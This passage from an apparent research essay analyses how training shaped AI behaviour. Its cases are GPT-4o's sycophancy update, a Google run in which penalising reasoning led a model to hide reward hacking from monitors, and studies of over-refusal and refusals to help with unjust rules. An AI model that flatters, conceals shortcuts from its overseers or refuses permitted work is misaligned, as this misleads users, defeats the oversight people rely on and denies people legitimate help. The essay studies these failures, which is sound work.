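According to OpenAI, the habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If those examples answered ordinary questions, a model could learn the habit by copying them faithfully, without overgeneralizing. Oldenburg and Tan's three newcomers ended up with pointless norms in much the same way, by treating one another's behaviour as evidence.

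The correction was slow for the same reason. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 began mentioning goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding assistant.

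OpenAI does not explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. Human raters may have liked creatures in playful answers, or a language model may have done the grading. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so it may be older than the reward. The company reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how many goblins would have appeared anyway.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a framework for measuring how much different training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to the goblins would require answers and scores from the training runs, which OpenAI has not released.

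### Thumbs up for flattery

In 2025 ChatGPT became known for flattery, which came from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

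A small calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up like this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. Training maximizes a weighted average of the two scores, the starting model gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.1.

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer's lead in points | Honest answers after training |
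|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 98% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 73% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 12% |

In a hypothetical example, raising the weight by ten percentage points leaves a mostly honest model, but raising it by another ten produces a model that flatters. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the weights or the ratings.

The episode fits the prediction that a learner that cannot ask why it is being praised cannot discount bad praise. Someone who has just read a compliment may give a thumbs-up because the answer was useful or only because it was pleasant, and the score is the same in both cases.

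Users may have sincerely enjoyed the model's agreement rather than rated it carelessly. The small group who tried the new model before launch seemed to like it. If users did enjoy the agreement, the model learned their preference correctly, and the mistake was treating momentary approval as the norm, even though OpenAI's own published principles for its models discourage flattery. The ratings also may not have been the main cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no test that separates their effects.

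The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The episode provides little evidence about recovery from bad feedback because OpenAI did not retrain the flattering model. It first changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and then restored an earlier version of the model.

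### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, which is earning a high score through an unintended shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows what happens inside a developer's training process, not how Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

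During training, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% is the fall in hacking words, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. If the 26% is a fair measure of the rise in hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking words must then have come from the model saying less about each shortcut it mentioned. A developer who monitored only the words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had probably increased.

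The model applied the correction too narrowly, to what it said about shortcuts but not to its use of them. This is the opposite of over-refusal, where a model applies a correction too broadly. A learner that read the penalty as a message would have concluded that shortcuts were wrong. This model seems to have behaved more like a reward maximizer, which only needs to avoid whatever triggers the penalty. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that training a model to maximize reward can favour treating safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence of what their makers want.

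But concealment alone does not distinguish the two kinds of learner. A child who gets into trouble for admitting that she hit her brother may understand that hitting is wrong and still stop admitting it. In Hoffman's terms, she has understood the norm without internalizing it.

Google had a comparison that OpenAI's explanations lack. In a similar run, after Google had stopped applying the penalty to the model's reasoning, words about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but not that it caused the additional hacking. The model could have been getting better at finding loopholes, as the more capable learners did in the dog-training experiments. Outsiders can't tell whether the penalty was the cause without the tasks and the transcripts.

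### Refusals in released models

Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the training data, but they can put the same questions to many models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this with 21 models whose weights anyone can download, many of them small and now old. They used four collections of prompts. Two language models sorted more than seven million responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The table shows results for five models on OR-Bench.

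| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two kinds of error were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that Cui and others had earlier found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal in 32 models, which seems to contradict this result. Both results can hold for their own samples. Several of the 21 models gave almost no unsafe answers, so a few extreme cases such as Airavata, which made both errors often, can hide a trade-off among the rest.

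Qwen-2.5-7B is the most instructive case because it made both errors in fewer than 1% of responses, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that resemble them. The theory would predict this result if the developers had trained the model on enough counterexamples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but nobody outside the company can check whether they did.

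Some refusals look as if the model applies a norm too broadly, to prompts that merely contain a certain word. When someone wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that this might be discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. If most mentions of a group in the training data are insults, the data fit both a rule against insulting the group and a rule against discussing it. It is unknown whether Meta's training data had this pattern.

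The rate of harmful responses to hostile prompts also varied by group and model. Airavata had the highest rate, responding harmfully to 9% of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities. These rates are less certain than the over-refusal rates, because the two judging models agreed well about over-refusal but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

Models from the same family tended to behave alike. Refusals of harmless ToxiGen prompts rose only from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and successive Qwen models all refused few of them. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that training after pretraining matters more than a model's size or design. But the sample contained too few generations for the differences between families to be statistically significant, and models in a family probably also share much of their pretraining data.

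Even if later training is responsible, the cause isn't necessarily people's preferences. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned a version of each model that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's usual example answers, and compared it with the released version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. For each model, the two versions scored about the same on over-refusal and the other safety tests. Gemini's over-refusal therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining and example answers, though the researchers caution against assuming the same of other companies' models.

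This doesn't quite rule out an influence from raters. If an earlier model trained on ratings wrote some of the example answers, the new model could have learned that model's habits from them, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

In all of these tests, a refusal counts as a mistake only if the request was harmless. Pattison and colleagues instead studied requests that involve breaking a bad rule. For example, a tenant wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families, or an employee wants to evade a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively.

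Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 such requests, including some about just rules for comparison. In the others, the rule had one of four defects:

- the authority had no right to make it;
- its content was unjust, arbitrary or obsolete;
- the authority applied it unfairly;
- the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Automatic checks removed cases where the injustice was debatable or where the user's plan gave a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. The researchers then sent the requests, with no system prompt, to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 classified each response by whether it gave usable help, and its classifications closely matched those of two human reviewers.

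The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about defective rules. This figure includes long, sympathetic responses that sent the user to a lawyer or a complaints office, so not every failure to help was a defense of the rule. The models helped with only 4.2% of the requests about just rules, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two kinds of rule.

Many of the requests called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm, such as how to get past a security system. The models still failed to help with 59.6% of the other requests, but they helped 33 percentage points more often when the rule was defective than when it was just. Among the risky requests, the difference was nine points.

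The type of defect made less difference. Models helped most when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least when the rule was sound but the user had a good reason to break it (22.7%). May pointed out that parents, too, rarely spell out such exceptions to children.

GPT-5.4 was the strictest family. Its five configurations helped in 8% to 11% of cases, and letting the model reason first made no difference. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests about defective rules and 33.5% of requests about just rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is merely more permissive, although that depends on the measure. Its gap of 24.5 percentage points is slightly larger than the average gap, but it was only 1.7 times as likely to help when the rule was defective, while the average model was almost six times as likely.

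In 57.5% of the cases with defective rules, the models discussed whether the rule should be obeyed, but they often still declined to help. The true share is probably lower, because the judge was more likely than the human reviewers to find such discussion. Still, the five- and six-year-olds in the island study showed a similar gap between stating a rule and applying it.

The results fit the prediction that a model trained to refuse help with wrongdoing will also refuse help with acts that only resemble wrongdoing. But there are other plausible explanations. One is that a deployed model has only the user's account. The test assumes that account is true, but a deployed model can't check whether the landlord really changed the rule afterwards. A cautious person might also suggest a lawyer, and the study has no human comparison to show how often people help.

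The second is that some companies may want this behaviour. A developer worried about lawsuits could instruct raters to prefer answers that point to legal channels. A model that learned this would be applying the company's norm correctly, even if a philosopher might object to it. The raters' instructions would show which explanation is right, but the test can't reveal them.

### Why Anthropic explains its rules

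Developers can try to prevent such overreach by telling a model what a rule is for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main document on the intended character of its models, generally favours judgment over strict rules and explains most of its rules.

One reason it gives is that training a model on a narrow rule may change its behavior more broadly. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about avoiding blame than about the person it is talking to. It might then act that way in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

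The argument depends on a model inferring from its own trained behaviour what kind of character would behave that way. Betley and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the broad misconduct of models trained on insecure code. But extending it from malicious code to an overcautious rule about therapists is a large step, because such a rule is at worst unhelpful, whereas malicious code is clearly wrong.

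Askell and colleagues describe this as Anthropic's "present understanding" and give no measurement for it, so it is a developer's rationale rather than a finding. Someone could test it by training one copy of a model on answers that give only the rule and another on the same answers with the reason added, then comparing how self-protective the two are on unrelated topics. Anthropic's experiments with explanations for a cheese preference had this form but did not deal with a model's view of itself.

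Even if explanations do help Claude, outsiders will find it hard to tell which part of the training is responsible. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write material that teaches the constitution, to write model answers, and to rank possible responses for training later versions. Claude has the written reasons when it ranks responses, but the rankings don't include them, so the next model gets those reasons only from the other materials.
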